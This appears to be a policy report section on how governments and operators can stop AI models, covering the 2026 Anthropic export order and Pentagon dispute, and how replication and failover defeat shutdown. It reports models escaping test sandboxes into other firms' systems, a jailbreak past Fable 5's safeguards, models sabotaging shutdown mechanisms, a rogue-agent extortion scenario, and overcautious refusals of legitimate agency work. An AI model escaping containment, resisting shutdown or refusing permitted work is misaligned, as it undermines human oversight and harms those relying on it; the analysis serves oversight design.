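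The Commission may soon open its first cases of this kind. According to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed in the summer that their models had broken out of test environments during cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The victims were Hugging Face and three other firms. A Commission office asked both companies for more information in October. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their answers and could open formal investigations that month.

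The Commission's authority over these incidents is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption covers such tests. Article 93 works by taking a model off the market, but a company can keep testing a model it does not sell. Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, months will have passed between the disclosures and any measure, so Article 93 is a poor tool for stopping an incident in progress.

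### US authorities

US regulators can usually close what they license, such as a nuclear plant or a bank. No federal agency licenses AI models, so none can stop a model by revoking its licence. Congress could create a shutdown power, but it has not enacted the AI Kill Switch Act or any similar bill. The President cannot create one alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Truman wanted to keep them running during a strike, but the same principle would apply to an order to stop.

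Some agencies can act against AI in their own sector. The Food and Drug Administration can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a medical device, which may include an AI that reads scans, if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. The order also requires the manufacturer to tell hospitals to stop using the device. The manufacturer can have a hearing within ten days, after which the agency may order a recall. But the agency may not recall a device from hospitals if it determines that removing it would endanger health more than leaving it in use. This is the clearest example in current law of a shutdown power that requires officials to weigh the loss of the service.

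A federal judge can also act quickly, by issuing a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for it, without hearing the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. The order lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once for the same length of time. For a longer preliminary injunction, the judge has to consider the balance of hardships and the public interest, so a hospital's dependence on the AI would count. The government also needs a legal claim, such as fraud, unlawful access to computers or a public nuisance, because danger alone doesn't give it one.

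The Justice Department used this route in 2011 against Coreflood, a network of computers infected with malicious software. A court let the government replace the network's control servers and send infected machines a command that stopped the software from running. The case shows that a court can authorise the government to stop software on many computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. But officials knew where the control servers were and had a working stop command.

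Export controls can work just as fast, and without a judge. The Commerce Department can notify a company by non-public letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies this as the likely basis of the June order against Anthropic. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but the article describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action and does not require the department to check which services rely on the product. The Act also does not let the department switch a model off for Americans inside the United States, although the Anthropic order had that effect.

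Emergency powers are broad but tied to particular threats. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. It doesn't obviously apply if a model run by an American company in the United States goes wrong without foreign involvement. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. Nobody has established whether an AI data centre is such a facility.

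Officials can soften an emergency ban for people who depend on the product. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the economic powers act to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from the US market. It let Kaspersky keep sending security updates to existing customers until 29 September, giving them about three months to find a replacement. The same rules could reach an AI provider under the control of a foreign adversary. A delay that long is suitable if officials can tolerate the security risk for a while, but not if an AI is already doing damage.

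State law adds little, and in Montana it may make a shutdown harder. The bill for Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act originally required operators to be able to disable an AI's control over critical infrastructure and return that control to people, but lawmakers removed this requirement. The enacted law requires operators to develop a reasonable risk management policy if a critical AI system controls all or part of their critical infrastructure, and to take a recognised framework into account. They can develop the policy after deployment, and a plan they have prepared under federal rules is enough.

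Under the same Act, state and local governments in Montana can restrict the private use of computing for lawful purposes only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Protecting a hospital from a dangerous AI would probably meet that test, but officials would have to be ready to prove in court that a narrower measure would not have worked. The Act doesn't bind federal agencies.

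### Cutting the electricity

If every other method fails, a government might try to cut power to the data centre. The October 2026 study by Colgan and colleagues at Brown University concludes that if the US had to stop an AI this way tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

The study uses a moderate scenario because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The scenario builds on the case of the mid-sized firm whose retrained model the developer cannot switch off. The firm uses the model as an agent for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins to extract payments from them. Officials would be more likely to look for a lawful route here, and the study finds that the realistic one is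 through the courts.

Electricity law is a poor basis for quickly cutting power to an AI system. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, or anticipate that activity inside one building could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then. Ordering network companies to cut the site off would not be much easier. Officials would have to reach many private firms, and any missed connection could defeat the effort. The study describes the available legal powers as ill-suited, untested or both.

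Backup power, which kept data centres running in the study's two recent events, is a separate obstacle. *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, a newsletter article by Gottlieb that cites Virginia's environmental regulator, reports that data centres used backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025. An order to the utility to cut power would therefore need a second order telling the data centre to keep its generators off. But a data centre company willing to obey could turn off its servers instead, so cutting the power is useful mainly against a company that is unwilling or out of reach.

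A sudden cutoff can also affect everyone else on the grid, because supply and demand have to stay in balance. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, cites the loss of more than three gigawatts of data centre demand in Virginia, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. He argues that policy has to address how data centres behave on the grid as well as what they cost. Disconnecting one building would be a much smaller shock, but it could be a serious one if officials disconnected a whole cluster because they were unsure which building held the AI.

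The study identifies five ways a power shutdown could fail. For example, people might struggle to find the right building or be unsure who has authority. A capable AI might also interfere with the people and equipment needed for a shutdown. The study criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

Colgan and colleagues describe their work as a diagnosis and do not propose a new law. They cover only US authority over sites where models are in use, which are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites where they are trained. They assume that the AI cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. If it can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, they accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work. They also exclude ordinary system failures, because those have an owner whom officials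 can order to act.

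## What happened when a government ordered AI models offline or demanded that they stay available?

In 2026, two parts of the US government took opposite positions on the same company's AI models. In February, the Defense Department threatened to force Anthropic to supply its Claude models without restrictions. It then moved to ban them, partly because it feared Anthropic might stop them from working when the military needed them. In June, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models because it was worried about who might use them, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer for about 18 days.

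### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

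Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its concerns to the government. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

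At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, the letter's central demand was that Anthropic obtain a licence, "until further notice", to export either model anywhere in the world or release it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

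Lutnick's stated target was foreign nationals, and he had not ordered a shutdown. But foreign nationals included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could not suspend only those users, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, the latest of its less powerful models. Customers that had built on Fable 5 could therefore switch to an older Anthropic model if their software worked well enough with it.

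### A new use of export law

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence because a product might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave the risk of such diversion as his reason. He did not say which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

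According to the law firm, the order was new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also departed from the department's advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked the power.

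Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether giving a foreigner access to Fable 5 counts as an export. The export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who prompts Fable 5 sees only its answer, not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is weak because people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version in the United States as an export.

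No court ruled on the dispute because the customer dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the customer. Without a ruling, the department could try the same approach again. Its main later step on remote access was an interim rule, announced on 16 November in BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), that concerns advanced chips and servers, not models.

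### Who lost what

The best documented losses were in cybersecurity. The order cut off the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, and Axios reported that it stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Within two days, security professionals had asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) counted more than 100 signers, and Fortune (2026) listed Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Zoom among their employers. The signers argued that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while adversaries were advancing quickly. This argument was about risk and did not depend on showing that an attack had succeeded because of the shutdown.

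The order also interrupted safety research. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access to them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A government that stops a model because it may be unsafe will usually want testers to keep working on it, but this order had no exception for them.

The customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint of 23 June, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could never regain the competitive ground it lost during a suspension. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and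 license" to use Fable 5.

Legion brought that claim against the government, not Anthropic. An 18-day stop in a 30-day month leaves 40% availability, far below any of the uptime promises discussed earlier. But contracts often excuse a provider that suspends service because the law requires it, so a customer in Legion's position may have little to gain from suing its supplier.

No hospital, grid company or emergency service appears to have reported an interruption, but this is weak evidence that such a stop is harmless. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so hardly any operator could have tested it, built a service on it and let its staff forget the old procedure. Older models also remained available. If the order had covered every Claude model, or had come after two years of use, a dispatch centre that relied on one to rank calls could have lost it on a Friday evening with 90 minutes'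 warning.

### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily, and the company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that the model could return "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they saw as a significant new use of export controls. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) reproduces their letter.

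On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed off. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic's description of the approved organisations as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Essential services were therefore among the first to regain access, two weeks after an order that had made no allowance for them. They could not fully rely on this access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

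Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that screens requests, to detect the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often.

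This fix disables one capability and sends the affected requests to an earlier model, while everything else keeps running. It took about two weeks to develop and test, so it was not available on the night of 12 June. Lutnick also had no obvious way to ask for it directly under export law, because a licence requirement controls who may receive a product, not what the product can do.

Whether the full suspension was justified depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If those findings are correct, taking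 Fable 5 offline removed very little danger.

Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government never published its own evidence. Officials also had to decide quickly, with a credible report but no agreed standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic acknowledges that no such standard exists and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. It objected to the order because it came without detailed reasons or such a process.

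Some observers had less sympathy for the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Others suspected that the order was further punishment for Anthropic's four-month-old quarrel with the Defense Department.

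### The threat to compel supply

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

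The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

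The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept orders that are necessary for national defence and to fill them before anyone else's. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors give priority to ventilators. A company that wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and a responsible person can face up to a year in prison. The Act also protects a company from damages claims when obeying an order makes it fail other customers.

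It is unclear whether the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The government ordinarily uses this power to make a company sell it an existing product before serving other customers. Forcing a company to sell on terms it has always refused would go beyond that use. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two prohibitions were regular terms because every version of its military policy contained them. The government could have answered that the rule does not protect restrictions on use, or directed Anthropic to accept the order anyway.

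Such an order would conflict most directly with a provider's decision to stop a model. If Anthropic had been under an order to supply Claude and then discovered a dangerous fault in it, switching the model off might have violated the order. The safe harbour would not have protected the company, because it covers harm that results from obeying. An order could include an exception for safety stops, but the Act does not require one.

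Hegseth never had to test any of this, because he chose the other option. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and announced a six-month phase-out. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

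### How long the department gave itself

On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the appeals court's opinion. The 180 days would have ended on 2 September, but a government lawyer said at a hearing on 30 July that the department expected to finish on 30 September, according to Parloff's live account, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

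A six-month phase-out makes sense for an organisation that has built a model into its work, because staff need time to find a replacement, test it and learn to use it. It fits less well with the claim that the model was a security risk. If officials had believed that Anthropic was about to sabotage Claude, leaving it in military systems for half a year would have been reckless. They may have judged that removing it suddenly was even riskier, much like the dispatch supervisor who hesitates to switch off a faulty AI because callers are waiting.

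### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

The government's first justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. It assumed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the department installed it and could therefore interfere during an operation. By August both sides agreed that no such access existed. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov, and its prohibitions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The monitoring built into the model could not intervene in what the model did, and Anthropic could not read the risk scores it recorded.

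The government then shifted its argument to the period before installation. Its lawyer told the court that the department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications, but cannot inspect a large AI model that way. He said the department also needs each new version, and every update gives the company another chance to add a hidden restriction. He pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, where Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025. He also said that a senior Anthropic official had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation, which suggested to the department that the company's moral views might influence a later model.

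Anthropic's lawyer replied that every advanced model is opaque and every developer has privileged access before delivery, so these facts could not distinguish Anthropic from other developers. The official had asked a question, and nobody had tried to interfere with the operation. The lawyer added that a real saboteur would have agreed to any terms and done the damage quietly, whereas Anthropic had argued in public about two restrictions the department had known about from the start. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the court found nothing to suggest that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously.

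The government later raised a real weakness in relying on a supplier. An operator that needs a provider's next update to stay competitive or secure depends on that provider, even if the provider has no off switch. The health agency's experience also shows that safeguards can interrupt legitimate public work without anyone intending harm. Both problems apply to every AI vendor. They are reasons to test each update before installing it and to keep the previous version as a fallback, but much weaker reasons to ban one vendor.

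### Two courts, two answers

The judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic. Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, but made clear that the department could stop using Claude and move to other suppliers. In her final ruling on 27 August, she held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation before her violated the statute. One of her reasons was that using the Defense Production Act, as the government had threatened on 24 February, would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger to it a few days later.

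The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, leaned toward the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation, even though the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted by longform.social.

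On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted the argument about future versions of the model. Its ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

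The two decisions can coexist because they concern different statutes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) also notes. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. Observers had expected the government to contest the California decision as well. Neither court had to decide whether the government could have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, so the Defense Production Act remains untested for this purpose.

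### Opposite dangers

The Commerce Department treated continued access to a model as the danger, while the Defense Department was concerned about the provider's control over the model. Both can be right, because a model that helps attackers does more harm the longer it stays available, while a model that soldiers rely on may do the most harm if it stops working or refuses a request in the middle of an operation.

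The difference in notice is harder to defend. The Defense Department, which depended on Claude, gave itself about six months to replace it, while Commerce gave everyone else about 90 minutes. Part of the gap is because Commerce saw the matter as urgent and the models it targeted were three days old. But the same kind of letter could take effect just as quickly against a model that hospitals had used for years, and export law would not entitle the hospitals to a phase-out.

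The two cases also differed in who could shut the model down. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because it controlled access to the model, but it could not disable Claude Gov once the department had installed it. Installation protects an operator's existing copies against a provider that changes its mind or an order like the one in June. However, if the model becomes dangerous, the provider cannot stop it, and a shutdown depends on the operator noticing the problem and being willing to switch the model off.

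## Why can measures that keep a service running make the AI behind it harder to stop?

Engineers make a service reliable by ensuring that no single failure can stop it. The recovery software they use usually cannot distinguish a deliberate stop from a breakdown, so it restores the service after either. An operator that controls the whole system can prevent this by switching off the recovery software first. A model is harder to stop when several organisations hold copies, as the Defense Department did with Claude Gov, because each one has to stop its own.

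### How a reliable AI service undoes a stop

Suppose a software firm runs three copies of the dispatch centre's call-ranking model on separate machines. Each copy can handle every call alone, so the service continues if one machine breaks. But if a technician shuts one copy down because it misjudges accents, the other two keep ranking calls with the same fault.

A health check tests each copy every few seconds, and calls go only to the copies that pass. The check usually tests only whether a copy responds, so the faulty copies that are still running pass and receive the calls that would have gone to the copy the technician shut down.

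Other software then replaces the missing copy. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, maintains a set number of copies and creates a new one whenever one fails or someone deliberately deletes it. In a demonstration by the programming tutorial site Baeldung, the next list of copies after a deletion showed a replacement that was already five seconds old. To keep the model off, the technician has to set the required number to zero, which is easy for anyone with permission to change that setting.

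A restart can also come much later. Docker, another common tool for running programs, lets operators choose a restart policy. Docker's *Start containers automatically* explains that under the "always" policy, a program that someone stopped by hand starts again when Docker itself restarts, while under "unless-stopped" it stays off. Under "always", a model that the supervisor stopped on Friday could return on Monday if routine maintenance restarts Docker.

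Larger services keep copies in several buildings and move traffic between them. On 20 October 2026 a Google data centre in London lost its grid supply at 6:53 am, and its servers lost power at 7:00. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automatic systems began moving work to neighbouring zones at 7:09. If officials had cut the power to stop an AI that had copies in those zones, the AI might have been running again within minutes. The sudden demand overloaded the neighbouring zones, and some customers could not move their work. But officials could not rely on such problems to stop an AI, and the overload also disrupted customers who had nothing in the affected building.

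Reliable services also store unfinished tasks so that a crash doesn't lose them. When power returned after an outage, Google's data-processing service, Dataflow, recovered all its jobs without losing data. Until then, jobs in the affected zone could not respond to cancellation requests. If someone cuts the power before cancelling the stored tasks, the work may therefore resume when the power comes back.

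AI agents are harder to stop because they can act through other systems. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them. For example, if a dispatch AI had already sent an ambulance to the wrong address, switching off the model would not turn the ambulance round. Perez compares a clean stop to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators must stop equipment in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident they want to prevent.

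Backup power, which kept data centres running in the two events described earlier, is the last layer. In London, batteries were supposed to carry the load for about five minutes while generators started. They never started because their controller detected voltage on a disconnected line and registered the supply as healthy. Google has since corrected the controller and requires staff to practise the emergency procedure twice per shift, including how to restore power by hand before the batteries run out. These changes are sensible, but they also make the building harder to shut down from outside.

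### The arithmetic of copies

A service keeps running as long as one copy survives, so stopping it requires stopping every copy. Brooker (2023) gives the standard formula for availability in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*. If each of N copies is available a fraction A of the time, and any one can carry the full load, the service is available a fraction 1 − (1 − A)^N of the time. With three copies at 99% each, the service is available 99.9999% of the time. Expected downtime in a 30-day month falls from 7.2 hours with one copy to less than three seconds with three.

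Adding copies makes a complete stop less likely. If a stop command reaches each copy independently with probability r, it reaches all N copies with probability r^N. The table sets both A and r to 0.99 for illustration.

| Copies | Service available | All copies stop, separate commands | All copies stop, one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 90.4% | 99% |
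| 50 | Almost 100% | 60.5% | 99% |

For separate commands to have a 99% chance of stopping all 50 copies, each command could fail only about once in 5,000 attempts.

A 60.5% chance of stopping all 50 copies can be less serious than it sounds, because on average only half a copy survives. One surviving copy of a ranking model would probably be overwhelmed by calls meant for 50, while one surviving copy of an agent that is breaking into other systems may be enough to continue the attack. Repeating the command raises the probability of stopping all 50 to 99.5%, if the second attempt has the same independent chance of reaching each remaining copy. Repetition doesn't help with a copy that is missing from the operator's records, because every attempt will miss it.

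These calculations assume that one copy's failure, or one command's success, doesn't affect the chances for the others. Real copies often share a building, a network or a software update. Brooker shows that if all the copies are in one data centre, the service can't be more available than the data centre. If the building is available 99.9% of the time, three copies inside it give about 99.9%, far below the 99.9999% that the simple formula predicts. Companies therefore try to separate their copies. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides its infrastructure into independent zones so that one fault is less likely to affect most of a service's machines. But this separation can also remove the shared point from which someone could have stopped all the copies.

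The last column of the table covers the case where one controller governs all the copies. If the command reaches the controller 99% of the time, and the controller then reliably stops every copy, the chance of a full stop is 99% whether there are three copies or 50. But the remaining 1% is more serious than a failure with separate commands, because all 50 copies keep running. Separate commands to 50 copies will almost certainly stop most of them.

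The number of independent controllers therefore matters more than the number of copies. If three controllers run 50 copies between them, the probability that all the copies stop is 97.0%. If 50 hospitals each run one copy on their own machines, that probability is 60.5%, even though no hospital has any redundancy.

### Contracts that add copies or controllers

Some continuity contracts have the same effect, because they give another party a copy of the software or the right to run it.

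Under a software escrow agreement, a developer deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells this service, lists the developer's insolvency, the end of support and a material breach of contract as examples. The guide also covers escrow for AI model weights, but only someone who holds the weights can deposit them. A customer that rents access to a model over the internet can deposit its own prompts and settings, but not the weights.

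In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, Jordaan promotes AI escrow from the company Codekeeper as protection against such shutdowns. A backup of a customer's prompts would have helped the customer rebuild on another model, but it couldn't have brought Fable 5 back. Jordaan also writes that almost no escrow deposits are complete or usable when Codekeeper first checks them. Codekeeper sells those checks, so it has an interest in the claim.

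A deposited copy of a model does not run by itself, so it does not interfere with a shutdown when it happens. It becomes dangerous if the contract makes a government shutdown order one of the events that trigger its release. The customer would then receive a new copy of a dangerous model because the government had ordered it withdrawn, unless officials knew about the deposit and prohibited the release.

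One measure that applies directly to AI models is letting customers hold the weights. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, reports that companies are increasingly adding open-weight models, which they can run themselves, as the fees for the most advanced models rise. Microsoft also offers AI models that run on a customer's own machines, even with no outside connection, according to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026). As with Claude Gov, only the customer can then switch the model off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres. Once it has spread widely across personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down.

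Step-in rights let a customer, or a company it chooses, take over a service when the supplier fails to provide it. They cover an AI model only if the contract also gives the new operator the weights and permission to run them. Microsoft announced a similar arrangement for Europe in 2025. If a court required Microsoft to suspend its services, European partners could keep them running with backup copies of its code stored in Switzerland. The commitment mentions code but not model weights. Most of the models Microsoft hosted at the time were open-source, so a partner might get those elsewhere, but it would need the owner's permission to run a proprietary one.

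In the same announcement, Microsoft promised to contest, in court if necessary, any government's order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel report that this promise is now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It indirectly protects the AI models on that cloud, since suspending the cloud would also stop them. It is less clear whether the promise covers an order against a single model, which would leave the rest of the cloud running.

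Microsoft made the promise because European customers feared that political conflict could cut them off, and the announcement contains no exception for safety orders. But the promise commits Microsoft to litigate, not to disobey, so it could switch off a dangerous model at once and challenge the order afterwards. The promise would delay a stop only if Microsoft waited for a ruling or persuaded a court to suspend the order during the case.

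### One authority over restarts

The most direct remedy is to give one controller authority over every restart. When it received a stop command, it would block new copies, freeze the task queue, revoke the AI's access to other systems and then shut down the running copies. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, an article for financial firms, recommends controls of this kind rather than closing a whole data centre.

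The controller should be outside the model. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. He explains that this need not prevent a shutdown, because a model only produces output and an ordinary program has to carry it out. Revoking that program's credentials (its passwords and digital keys) works regardless of what the model produces.

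Under central control, a mistake can spread as fast as a command to stop. On 12 June 2025 a faulty policy change crashed the system that authorises requests to Google's cloud services around the world. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers had built a "red button" to disable the faulty part. They identified the cause within ten minutes and finished rolling out the button about 40 minutes after the incident began. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

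A kill switch can itself cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, used one to turn off an internal testing tool. They had used the switch many times, but never on the type of rule involved here. The command reached the whole network within seconds and triggered an old bug. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. An operator should therefore test a kill switch on the system it is meant to stop, starting with a small part of that system.

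The controller also needs to verify who is giving the command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A prankster could shut down the AI at a dispatch centre with a similar weakness.

### Permission that expires

A stop command can fail because it never arrives. Expiring permission avoids this problem because the AI needs regular approval to keep running and stops if none arrives.

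*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips that stop working unless their authorisation is renewed, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential operation. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which returns a digitally signed licence valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds to an allowance, which falls with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit blocks its part of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of a current high-end chip.

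*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip without a valid licence can keep working at reduced capacity. That would give an operator time to switch to a fallback, but it would also let a dangerous AI keep running more slowly.

The main drawback of licences that need renewing is that a failure in the renewal system can stop every user's chips. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore communication or deliver new licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. But longer licences also delay a stop. If each licence lasts three days and the operator renews it daily, the chips can keep running for at least two days without contact, but a dangerous AI might run for up to three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. With hourly licences, the stop takes at most an hour,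 but a two-hour network fault shuts down every service on those chips. Petrie's licences limit the number of operations, so a chip that works slowly could keep running for longer than planned.

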